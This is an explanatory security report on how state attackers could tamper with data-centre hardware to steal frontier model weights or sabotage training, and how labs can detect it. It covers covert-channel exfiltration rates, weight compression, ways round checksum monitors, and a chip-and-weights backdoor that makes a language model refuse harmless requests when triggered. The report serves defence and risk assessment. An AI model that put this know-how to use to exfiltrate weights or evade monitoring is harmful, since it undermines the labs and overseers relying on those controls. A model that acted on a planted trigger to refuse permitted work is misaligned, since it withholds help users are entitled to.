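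Inference uses finished weights that stay the same for weeks or months, so the attacker can collect slices slowly. The model is also spread over fewer servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has about 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, so two could hold the 2 TB model. A modern rack-scale system has room for more than two copies of even the largest frontier models, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk.

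One accelerator in a 72-GPU rack would still hold only about 28 GB of the 2 TB model. But a part that serves the whole rack, such as the network connection through which the weights arrive, could read all of it unless the weights stay encrypted until they reach the accelerators. Inference machines also constantly send answers to the outside world, and stolen data could be hidden in that traffic. Developers may also run inference at many sites, some of them abroad, where IAPS considers data centres especially vulnerable. If a lab can closely inspect only some of its machines, inference racks and checkpoint storage are the best places to start when the concern is theft.

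### Selecting and storing what matters

An accelerator moves terabytes a second between its memory and its cores, far more than a small implant could record. But during inference the accelerator reads the same weights repeatedly, so a Trojan inside it could copy a different small piece each time. Outside the accelerator, the weights mostly travel when a machine loads the model, so an implant there must store a great deal quickly or wait for the next restart to copy more.

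Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a defence against this kind of piecemeal collection. The server regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces collected in different intervals no longer fit together. They also found a way to realign the pieces. When they inserted one realigned layer into a smaller model, they recovered useful performance with only tens of training steps, but rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder. The defence would slow a state attacker, but a lab shouldn't rely on it to prevent theft.

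An implant can easily store a key, but identifying it is hard. A 256-bit key looks like any other 256 random bits, so the attacker has to know where the software keeps it and when it will appear. To put keys out of reach, Thiergart and colleagues want every accelerator in a weight enclave to have a dedicated secure element for keys, which the host cannot access. An implant elsewhere on the board would then find no readable key.

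### Getting the data out

IAPS distinguishes three ways for weights to leave a data centre over a connection: the main network, the management network and covert channels. A covert channel is a hidden path such as radio, sound or small changes in normal traffic. Sending $S$ bytes at $R$ bits per second takes $8S/R$ seconds. The table gives this time for several secrets. All the sizes are assumptions, and the times ignore interruptions and error correction.

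| Secret | Assumed size | At 10 bit/s | At 10 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 26 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Description of an algorithmic idea | 10 kB | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Code for a training pipeline | 2 MB | 19 days | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| One accelerator's slice | 31 GB | About 800 years | 289 days | 2.9 days |
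| Whole model | 2 TB | About 50,000 years | About 50 years | 185 days |

The speeds cover most of the range researchers have achieved. MIRI surveyed covert channels for a different purpose, checking whether a state that owns the data centre is cheating on an AI agreement. Purpose-built hidden hardware can send several Mbit/s through power lines or steel. Ordinary server memory, with no added hardware, has leaked data by radio at 300 kbit/s at very close range and 100 kbit/s through a concrete wall. Software that varies a processor's power draw has sent data at 1 kbit/s, and a magnetic signal has carried data out of a shielded cage at 40 bit/s.

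These are mostly laboratory results over centimetres or metres, so a thief would also need a receiver close by. The cheating state in MIRI's scenario can install whatever it likes in its own building, while a spy inside an AI lab's data centre has much less freedom. The megabit figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an assessor should expect.

Even so, the size of the weights protects them only if the implant's channel is slow. Sending 2 TB would take decades at 10 kbit/s but about six months at 1 Mbit/s, and an OC5 operation can last for years. If the implant can use the normal network, the theft would take about four and a half hours at 1 Gbit/s.

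A limit on outgoing data caps how much an attacker can steal by any method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. But legitimate traffic can exceed the size of the model. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which adds up to 3 TB a day.

The limit also has to cover every way data can leave the building. If a lab sends a failed part back to its supplier intact, an implant inside it can carry out stored data without using the network.

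### Checking the 2 TB assumption

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights", which implies about 2 TB or more. A model takes up 2 TB if it has 2 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 4 trillion at 4 bits.

Outside estimates are higher but very uncertain. Thompson, who compiles data on model sizes, reports a method that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. Li inferred the size of closed models from how many facts they recall, using 89 open models as a guide. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is no longer the company's newest model, is about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. At 8 bits per parameter, transferring weights in that size range at 1 Mbit/s would take between 296 days and about seven years.

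Newer models are sometimes smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion, both probably an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4. Copying GPT-4o out at 1 Mbit/s would take under three weeks at 8 bits per parameter. But the forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* uses a 24-fold increase in size between a 2026 model and a 2028 one. A lab should use its own figures and do the calculation for the smallest model whose theft would matter, which may be much smaller than its largest.

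### How much compression helps the thief

An attacker can also compress the weights before sending them. Engineers already compress models to run them cheaply, but an attacker can compress them more because the stolen copy doesn't have to work immediately. Brown and colleagues compressed models severely and then repaired the damage with further training.

Their best result came from reducing a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After retraining on a billion tokens (a token is a short piece of text), its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The larger Qwen2-7B did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter, and to 65.5% even at 3 bits, although the team retrained it on just 50 million tokens.

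Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress, perhaps by more than 100 times. They found that the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test that model's abilities. The figure is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not yet demonstrate an attack.

The gain also depends on the precision at which the weights are stored, because the 16-fold figure assumes 16 bits. If the 2 TB model has 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits, reducing it to 1.15 bits per parameter leaves about 290 GB. Copying that out takes 27 days at 1 Mbit/s and about seven years at 10 kbit/s. A lab would still be fairly safe from this attack if it can keep all covert channels below 10 kbit/s, but it would have only weeks to notice the theft if it allows 1 Mbit/s.

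Compressing the model also takes computing power. An attacker who controls the server's software can use its processors, though staff might notice the extra load. A small implant tapping a link has far less computing power, and it may never capture enough of the model to compress it well.

### Going unnoticed for long enough

Longer transfers give the defender more chances to notice. If the chance of detection is $d$ each day and the transfer takes $T$ days, the attacker succeeds with probability

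$$(1-d)^T.$$

Brown and colleagues use this formula with a daily detection chance of 0.1%. They assume an attacker who has already broken into an inference server and hides data in the answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts. With the most favourable of their text-only inputs, stealing a 3.6 TB model takes 6,000 days and has about a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the model 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to 83%.

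The detection rate matters as much as the compression. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the same 188-day theft succeeds only 15% of the time. Nobody has measured this rate for a hidden implant, and Brown and colleagues call their value "highly situational". They also leave out hardware security and the possibility that faster transfers are easier to spot. An assessor can best use the formula to work out how good the monitoring would have to be.

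Monitoring may not be that good. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that the networks linking accelerators have no inspection or enforcement points. Weights may therefore move inside the cluster unseen, which makes the site boundary the main place to catch a theft.

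Anthropic's report describes limits on outgoing bandwidth at the boundaries of sensitive environments, meant to make stealing weights slower and easier to detect. It also says employees might notice jobs that use an unusual amount of bandwidth. However, the protections in the report are not designed to stop states that specifically target the company, and an employee watching jobs would not see an implant that used its own radio.

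It is also possible to detect theft after the fact. Brown and colleagues embedded a hidden mark in a model's weights that recorded when and where the copy was made. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. If a state ran the stolen model only on its own secret systems, the owner would also have no copy to check.

### Whether implants suit small secrets better

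Keys and short ideas are much easier to send out than the weights because they are far smaller. A 10 bit/s channel is too slow to steal a model but can send a 256-bit key in under half a minute. Shielding that would prevent direct theft of the weights may therefore do nothing to protect keys. But sending a secret is only one of the five conditions, and keys, credentials and ideas differ a lot on the others.

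Algorithmic ideas are the clearest case where size offers no protection. RAND's report on algorithmic insights says some insights take a few sentences to explain, while others fill tens of thousands of lines of code. The 2 MB in the table is based on the latter. RAND finds no strong link between an insight's value and its size, and concludes that insights lack a natural "size defense". *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also says such secrets can be a couple of lines of code, which makes them much harder to secure than weights.

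The value of stolen weights to a state depends on what it already has. RAND explains that stolen weights give an adversary a working model at once. A stolen training method can improve every later model, but only if the adversary has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a state with a large AI programme of its own might well prefer to steal the method.

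It is much less clear that an implant in the cluster is a good way to steal an idea. Implants can recognise a file format more easily than a useful idea, and much of the relevant knowledge is in documents, conversations and people's heads. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about human intelligence. Some of the traditional cybersecurity specialists questioned whether advanced physical protection was worth its cost, but most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought it essential against states.

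The main defence RAND recommends is to divide information into compartments, which also limits what an altered machine can access. Its second-highest security level adds tamper protection for server racks and independent checks of the hardware supply chain. The highest level adds separate purchasing channels for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier can't reach them all.

Credentials are small and often easier to recognise than ideas, but they expire. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and rejects requests for sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. A password sent to a foreign intelligence service may therefore be useless by the time anyone tries it. The rule on network locations helps less against residual tampering, because an implant in an approved machine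 is already in an approved location. An implant that can send requests as well as intercept data could use the credential immediately, but it would still need a second employee's approval to access the weights.

A stolen key helps only an attacker who can also obtain the encrypted copy of the weights. That copy is as large as the original and doesn't compress, because good encryption makes data look random. An attacker with the key therefore still has to copy just as much data, but may be able to take it from somewhere easier than the cluster. Encrypted weights may sit in backups or cloud storage with weaker protection, since the operator relies on the encryption. They may also be carried on physical media, which the SL5 draft requires to be encrypted and used for transfers too large for an enclave's outgoing limit. Anyone who copied such a drive in transit would have the whole encrypted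 model and need only the key.

The strongest case for treating small leaks as a route to the weights is that a leaked key can decrypt a copy the attacker already has. The assessor should list every place where an encrypted copy is stored or sent, along with the key that decrypts it and every machine that ever holds that key. Using a separate key for each copy limits the damage from one leak. Replacing a key later does not protect a copy that has already been stolen, so the lab should guard encrypted drives as closely as unencrypted ones.

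## Judging whether tampering can sabotage a training run

A saboteur doesn't need to get any data out of the building, so two of the five conditions for stealing weights, storing the data and sending it out, don't apply. Limiting outgoing traffic also doesn't stop a chip from producing wrong results. The altered part still has to reach a machine used in the run and change something that matters, and the damage has to last until the lab relies on the model. If the implant can't send data out, though, the saboteur has to guess whether it works.

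In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model and computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that text. It then computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and updates the parameters. A saboteur might want to stop or slow this process, make the finished model worse without anyone noticing, or plant a chosen behaviour in it.

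Stopping the run is easiest, because the attacker can use any part that can crash a server, including a power supply or a cable, and needs to know nothing about the model. Making the model worse requires tampering with a part that handles the arithmetic or the data, such as an accelerator, its memory or a link between accelerators. The errors must be large enough that later training steps don't correct them, but small enough that staff don't notice them. Planting a behaviour in the model requires specific errors in specific places. In the experiments published so far, the attacker also had the model's weights and could edit them.

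### Why a state might want to

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case that states will sabotage one another's AI projects. They argue that a state with a commanding lead in AI could threaten every other state's security, so rivals will act before it gains that lead. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The options they describe range from quietly degrading a training run to openly striking data centres.

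Critics doubt that this would keep the peace. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object to the nuclear analogy because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this scheme relies on attacking first. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states can't see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. Neither objection is about whether a state would try sabotage, and a state that misreads its rival's progress might well act too early.

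Covert hardware tampering also fits the deterrence argument badly. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and a lab that learns of an implant can remove it. Delay is the more plausible motive, and it is worth most to a state that is slightly behind. A state that hopes to steal the finished model has a reason not to damage it, so an assessor shouldn't assume that the same operation will fully pursue both theft and sabotage.

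### Slowing a run down

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that every GPU must be working for the run to make progress. Drawing on Meta's experience, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a run of that size would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, so a synchronous run would spend only 44% of its time training. Their alternative restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the failure, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

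These figures imply about 80 natural failures a day. Under synchronous training, an attacker who wants to waste another 10% of each day has to cause roughly 14 more, and the total of 94 might be mistaken for natural failures in a bad week. With the 3-minute stall, the attacker has to cause 48 extra failures a day, which would be hard to miss. Better recovery from ordinary faults therefore also helps defend against this kind of sabotage.

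Keeping up the attack is harder than starting it, because Meta aggressively removes GPUs that malfunction. If a lab removed every server after its first suspicious crash, an attacker would need about 1,400 altered servers to cause 14 crashes a day for 100 days. Tampering with equipment that many servers share would work better, but the failures would look less ordinary. Of 678 unexpected interruptions on a run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 155 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, 36 to network switches or cables, and only two to cooling. Operators who see repeated cooling failures should be looking for a cause well before they consider sabotage, and would probably find the tampering whether or not they suspected it.

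### The natural rate of wrong answers

Quiet sabotage would have to hide among silent data corruption, in which a processor gives a wrong result without raising an error. As an early benchmark, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

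Both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed. ByteDance has since looked for those directly by running a detection system called AEGIS on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs and slightly more than one a day on 100,000. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

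Natural faults resemble sabotage in several ways. Every incident in the ByteDance deployment came from a lasting defect that recurred on the same GPU, so recurrence is no sign of tampering. Some GPUs go wrong only on certain operations or ranges of numbers, as a Trojan with a trigger would. A late start doesn't prove tampering either. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, traced the history of confirmed cases at ByteDance and found that 25% appeared in tests before deployment, while about 40% appeared around a year after it. The chips' error-correction counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal throughout.

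Staff who find a chip producing wrong answers will therefore reasonably assume that it is defective rather than sabotaged. They may not suspect the hardware at first. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers who spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before considering a faulty GPU. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems or silent corruption to seven hosts, and finding the cause took between several hours and multiple days each time. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

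Ordinary hardware faults can disguise tampering in only a few chips. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might produce one natural incident a day, each with its own pattern. If fifty chips from one shipment made the same mistake on the same inputs, ordinary wear would be a poor explanation. A lab can see such a pattern only if it records the details of each fault and the origin of each chip, and compares them across the fleet.

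### Why training absorbs most random errors

Training tolerates small errors because the cluster averages the gradient over many workers. An error $e$ from one of $N$ workers changes the average by only $e/N$. The gradient is already noisy because each batch contains different text, and later steps without errors partly correct a bad update.

Averaging across workers doesn't help against enormous errors. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping bit $j$ of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by $2^{2^j}$. The factor is 2 for the lowest exponent bit and $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, for the highest. Averaging an error that large over 10,000 workers makes no practical difference. The loss jumps, or the calculation produces NaN (not a number) and staff have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

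Ma and colleagues studied real faults using 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the gradient's size. During pre-training, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner. But the weights drifted apart, at similar rates on most of the machines even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly started the drift, which then grew by itself.

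Hardware errors can change how a model trains without making it less accurate. When researchers fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. On one faulty machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on one task, and the resulting model scored zero where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Spikes on other machines came earlier, and those models recovered. The timing of an error can therefore matter as much as its size, although a lab that tests its final model would almost certainly notice a score of zero.

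These experiments used one machine at a time, so every calculation ran on faulty hardware. That exaggerates the effect compared with one bad server among thousands. But the runs were also short and the models small by frontier standards. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, also based on real faulty hardware, links the damage strongly to how stable the training is, so a result from a stable run may not apply to a less stable one.

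The loss is a poor way to detect moderate errors. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or by 10%, the loss moved by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. When they followed real faults, wrong values appeared well before any change was visible in the loss.

Some errors also last longer than others. Xia and colleagues injected random bit flips into different parts of two small models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters, at 1% of training steps. Errors in most parts of the forward calculation caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the values that determine which earlier words the model attends to, caused a small jump but the largest difference at the end of the run, which is roughly what a saboteur trying to avoid notice would want. However, they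 measured the damage against the variation between error-free runs, whose final losses were within 0.0005 of each other, so an effect can be clear in their results and still too small to matter.

Random bit flips may also be a poor stand-in for real faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of a production-class GPU at the level of individual logic gates, which took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the resulting errors.

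The gap between random errors and chosen ones is even bigger. Suppose each corrupted step moves a parameter by a small amount $b$. Over $T$ steps, the parameter drifts by about $b\sqrt{T}$ if the direction is random and by $bT$ if it is always the same. After 10,000 corrupted steps, the consistent error has moved it 100 times as far. Later gradients counteract both kinds of error, so the real difference would be smaller, but the fact that training tolerates random faults is still only weak evidence that it would tolerate an intelligent attacker.

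Work on finished models supports the same conclusion. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by changing 13 chosen bits out of 93 million. Fewer than ten bit flips can ruin a language model with a billion parameters. These attackers used their knowledge of the weights to choose the bits. During training the weights change at every step, and a collapse that large would make the lab return to a checkpoint. The result is therefore more relevant to a saboteur who wants to stop a service than to one who wants to degrade a model unnoticed.

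### Accelerators built to misbehave

Published research on malicious AI chips mostly concerns models in use rather than in training. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. They adjusted up to three of the model's artificial neurons to respond unusually strongly to a trigger, such as a small red square in the picture. The model still classifies such pictures correctly on an unaltered chip. A hardware Trojan in the altered chip monitors those neurons and changes the final answer when they respond strongly. Scanning the model finds nothing because the part of the backdoor that changes the answer is in the chip.

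*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026), by a team with many of the same members, extended the idea to language models. The edited weights contain the unwanted response, and the chip detects the trigger and supplies a signal that activates the response. In one test, the planted behaviour was to refuse harmless requests. With the trigger present, a 3-billion-parameter model refused 99.9% of the time on the altered chip but only 3.3% on an unaltered one. The trigger could also be a word the model generated, so filtering users' prompts would not have blocked it.

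*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes how a malicious manufacturer could make a chip wear out early by swapping the inputs to some of the adders in its multipliers. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, the results stay correct and the chip passes its tests, but some transistors age much faster. After a few years, they become too slow and the chip starts to produce errors.

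| Study | Evidence | Main result | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMLOCK | Image classifiers on custom chips for small devices; GPUs out of scope | 100% success on three standard image sets, with chip overhead as low as 0.01% | The full model, the ability to edit it, and access to the chip's design or manufacture |
| Language-model backdoor | Models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters; circuit design for a programmable chip | 69% to 99.9% success, depending on model and task | The same, plus a small set of sample inputs |
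| Early wear | Circuit simulation and ageing models | Average accuracy loss over four years of 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers, the type behind language models | The circuit's design and typical inputs, but nothing about the model |

The circuit in the language-model study adds only four logic elements and six one-bit registers to a design with hundreds of thousands of them. That count is suspiciously low for a circuit that makes up to eight comparisons of 32-bit numbers, and Amgain and colleagues note that totals vary slightly between runs of the design software. The Trojan is probably still tiny in practice. But the host design runs a toy model with about 260,000 parameters, so the success rates and the overhead were measured on systems of very different size. Amgain and colleagues also did not evaluate physical tests of the chip, such as measuring its power draw.

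Neither backdoor would be easy to use against a frontier lab. Both assume a supplier who receives the customer's model, alters it, and returns it with a chip made to run it. A frontier lab trains its own weights and doesn't send them to the GPU maker. Software also decides which GPU cores handle which numbers, and can change that with every update, so a fixed circuit can't easily find a particular neuron. An attacker would also need an insider or an intrusion to edit the weights, and with that access might need the Trojan only to get past the lab's scans of the finished model.

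These backdoors also stay with the hardware. The model behaves normally again on untampered chips, so the backdoors could affect a service but would not corrupt the trained weights. Altered training chips would have to push the gradient in the same meaningful direction over many steps to plant a behaviour in the weights. None of the three studies attempted this. An assessor can rate it as the least likely form of hardware sabotage, though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

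The early-wear attack, by contrast, requires no knowledge of the model and would also work on general-purpose processors, according to Heidary and Joardar. But it can't be aimed, and its four-year timescale is much longer than a training run. It could gradually raise the failure rate of a rival's whole fleet, and natural ageing would be the obvious explanation. The attack is therefore suited to wearing down a rival's hardware over years, not to sabotaging a particular training run, and a lab that replaces its accelerators frequently would avoid most of the damage.

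### Checks that could catch sabotage

Since the loss and the chip's own sensors can both look normal, a lab has to check the chip's calculations, most directly by repeating them and comparing the results. This works best when training is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same bits. Ordinary training isn't, because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Zheng and colleagues report that making training deterministic at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut the time spent on debugging by 70%.

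Replicas reduce the extra computation needed to compare results. A large cluster usually trains many copies of the model in parallel, each on different text. If two copies receive the same text for a few steps, every intermediate result should match. ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, compares fingerprints of the results that one group of GPUs passes to the next, which adds about 3% to the running time. Checking after every operation would add 684%. However, the company uses SDCHunter only after something has looked wrong, so it might never check for sabotage that causes no obvious problem. Ma and colleagues propose a spare replica that keeps repeating the work of different workers during normal training. That would suit a lab worried about sabotage better because it checks even when nothing looks wrong.

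Algorithmic checksums avoid repeating the whole calculation. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices. If a chip computes $C=AB$, then for a vector $v$ it should also be true that

$$Cv = A(Bv).$$

For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, checking this takes on the order of $n^2$ operations instead of the $n^3$ needed to repeat the multiplication. $v$ is usually a column of ones, so multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row.

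Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable on their faulty machines. Rounding makes the two values being compared differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so a real error can be mistaken for rounding. Lei and colleagues had more success with their system, AEGIS, which computes the checksums at higher precision and repeats any calculation that looks suspicious. It also compares results that training software already computes twice to save memory. In ten runs on each of eight machines with known faults, AEGIS detected all eight, while the GPU vendor's diagnostic tests detected two. It slowed production training by 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

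Other methods look for suspicious effects and then repeat the computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flag potentially harmful parameter updates and recompute the latest step, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues always compute the queries and keys twice, because errors there last longest and are least visible. This and their other protections add 1.7% to 6.8% to the running time.

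All these methods are designed to catch accidental faults, so a deliberate attacker can get around them. Repeating a calculation on the same chip catches intermittent faults, but not a Trojan that makes the same mistake every time. An attacker who knows that $v$ is a column of ones can add errors that cancel within each row. Using a secret random $v$, as in Freivalds' algorithm, prevents the attacker from planning errors this way. If $v$ consists of random zeros and ones and the arithmetic is exact, a wrong product passes a single check at most half the time, so it would pass 20 independent checks less than once in a million times. Errors smaller than the rounding would still get through. The suspect chip also shouldn't choose $v$ or report the result.

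The same reasoning applies to monitors inside the chip. Rahaman and colleagues designed counters that check a model's activity for signs of flipped bits. The counters take up less than 4% of the chip's area and caught between 74% and 95% of attacks on language models. They may be useful against an outsider who disturbs the memory, but a manufacturer who builds a Trojan into the chip can also tamper with the counters.

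To detect sabotage, the lab should repeat the calculation on different hardware, and how different depends on the attack. Two GPUs of the same model give bit-for-bit identical results when both work correctly, so comparing them will expose an interposer or a single altered chip. If every chip of that model carries the Trojan, both will give the same wrong answer. Only a different design, from another vendor or at least another generation, would give a different answer, but its rounding also differs, so the lab has to accept small mismatches and will miss errors of that size. It makes sense to run exact comparisons continuously between GPUs from different shipments, and a smaller number of approximate comparisons against another design.

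### How much recomputation is enough

Suppose a lab picks a share $f$ of its training steps at random and recomputes them on other hardware, and that the comparison exposes any corrupted step it covers. If the attacker corrupts $m$ steps, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

A 100-day training run has 432,000 steps if each step takes 20 seconds, the average that Salpekar and colleagues give for Meta's largest cluster.

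| Steps the attacker corrupts | 0.01% recomputed | 0.1% recomputed | 1% recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 432 (0.1% of the run) | 4% | 35% | 99% |
| 4,320 (1% of the run) | 35% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Recomputing 0.1% of the steps takes about a thousandth of the run's computing power. The lab would almost certainly catch an attacker who corrupts one step in a hundred, the rate Xia and colleagues used in their experiments, but would almost certainly miss one who corrupts ten steps in total. That attacker would have to do lasting damage in ten attempts without causing a visible spike, which the evidence on how training absorbs errors suggests is difficult. A backdoor activated by a rare trigger is harder to catch, because the sample will probably never contain the trigger.

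If the comparison detects a corrupted step only with probability $q$, the formula becomes $1-(1-fq)^m$. For a Trojan present in both the original and the checking hardware, $q$ is close to zero, and recomputing more steps does not help. The lab also has to choose the steps to check secretly, and only after the cluster has finished them, or an implant could compute correctly whenever a check is due. The lab therefore has to keep fingerprints of every step's results and enough information to rerun any step.

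Recomputing a whole step on a few spare machines is unreliable because using a different number of GPUs can change the result. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did. The check should therefore repeat one replica's share of a step in exactly the original arrangement. With 100 replicas, this takes a hundredth of the compute needed to repeat the full step, but it also has only a hundredth of the chance of covering the altered chip. Using the saved compute to check more steps makes up for the lower chance.

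Detecting sabotage late is useful only if the lab can still go back to a clean model. If the lab recomputes 0.1% of steps and the attacker corrupts 1% of steps, the first detection comes after 100,000 steps on average, or 23 days. To be 95% sure of having a checkpoint from before the sabotage began, the lab would have to keep some checkpoints for about 70 days. Recomputing 1% of steps would cut that to seven days.

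## Weighing hardware tampering against a state's other routes

A state that wants to steal a lab's weights or sabotage a training run can often get in without tampering with hardware. It can exploit a flaw in the lab's software, log in with stolen credentials or recruit someone who works there. How much a lab should spend on hardware checks depends on how often a state would prefer tampering to those routes.

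### What each route costs a state

A rough way to compare routes is to give each one an expected value of

$$pV - c - xL,$$

where $V$ is what success is worth to the state, $p$ is the chance of success, $c$ is the extra cost of the operation, $x$ is the chance that the victim traces it to the state, and $L$ is the harm that would follow.

If a state values a frontier model at $1 billion, raising its chance of success by five percentage points is worth $50 million, five times the budget of an OC4 operation. Such a state will care much more about its chance of success and risk of exposure than about cost. For a target worth $10 million, the same increase is worth only $500,000, so the state will usually choose the cheapest route.

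| Route | Extra cost to the state | Lead time | Risk of exposure | Precision | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Very low | Hours to weeks | Low | Limited to what the account can do | The method, but rarely the credential |
| Software flaw | Low if the state already has one | Days to months | Low to moderate | Good once inside the network | Every user of the product, until they patch it |
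| Recruited employee | Moderate | Months to years | High for the recruit, lower for the state | Very good | A trained candidate can apply to several labs |
| Altered shipment | High without control of the shipping route | Months | Moderate, with physical evidence | Good for the customer, poor for the machine's job | The technique, but each shipment is a new operation |
| Alteration at the factory | Very high without control of the factory | Months for a board, years for a chip | Grows with every unit sold | Poor | Every unit sold |

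These entries are judgements, and a lab's defences can change them. Recruiting staff, for instance, is less risky for a state than it may seem. RAND (2024) explains that recruiters can hide whom they work for and fit their story to the employee's own beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might agree to help an apparent campaign to slow it down, and one who reports the approach may have no evidence that a state was behind it. Employees can also find out which machines hold the model, which someone altering a server at a supplier usually can't.

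Physical tampering can also be cheap. According to RAND, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs as little as $180. The expensive parts are reaching the right machine and hiding the change from later inspections. RAND adds that attackers are more likely to be caught in physical operations and often face heavier penalties, although a state can anonymously hire local criminals for an easy break-in.

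The victim can also keep an altered board, examine it and show it to allies, which gives a lab some power to deter tampering it can't prevent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes a similar argument about chips that would verify AI treaties. Ansari wants the hardware to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' methods do, but doesn't expect it to be tamper-proof.

States can also combine routes. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, the attackers reportedly set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant with a USB device. Similarly, an employee who supplied serial numbers could make tampering at a supplier much more precise.

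### What control of factories and shipping saves

To alter a shipment abroad, a state has to learn when it will move, reach it, open it, reseal it and return it before anyone complains. A state with authority over the factory, port or carrier can skip most of these steps by ordering companies to cooperate and keep quiet, and its officers run little risk of arrest.

Outsiders can still get hold of data-centre equipment. Fortune (2026) describes a black market in stolen equipment and reports that investigators near Chicago recovered $1.3 million worth in one case. But thieves don't have to put the equipment back, so these thefts are only weak evidence that an outsider could alter a shipment unnoticed.

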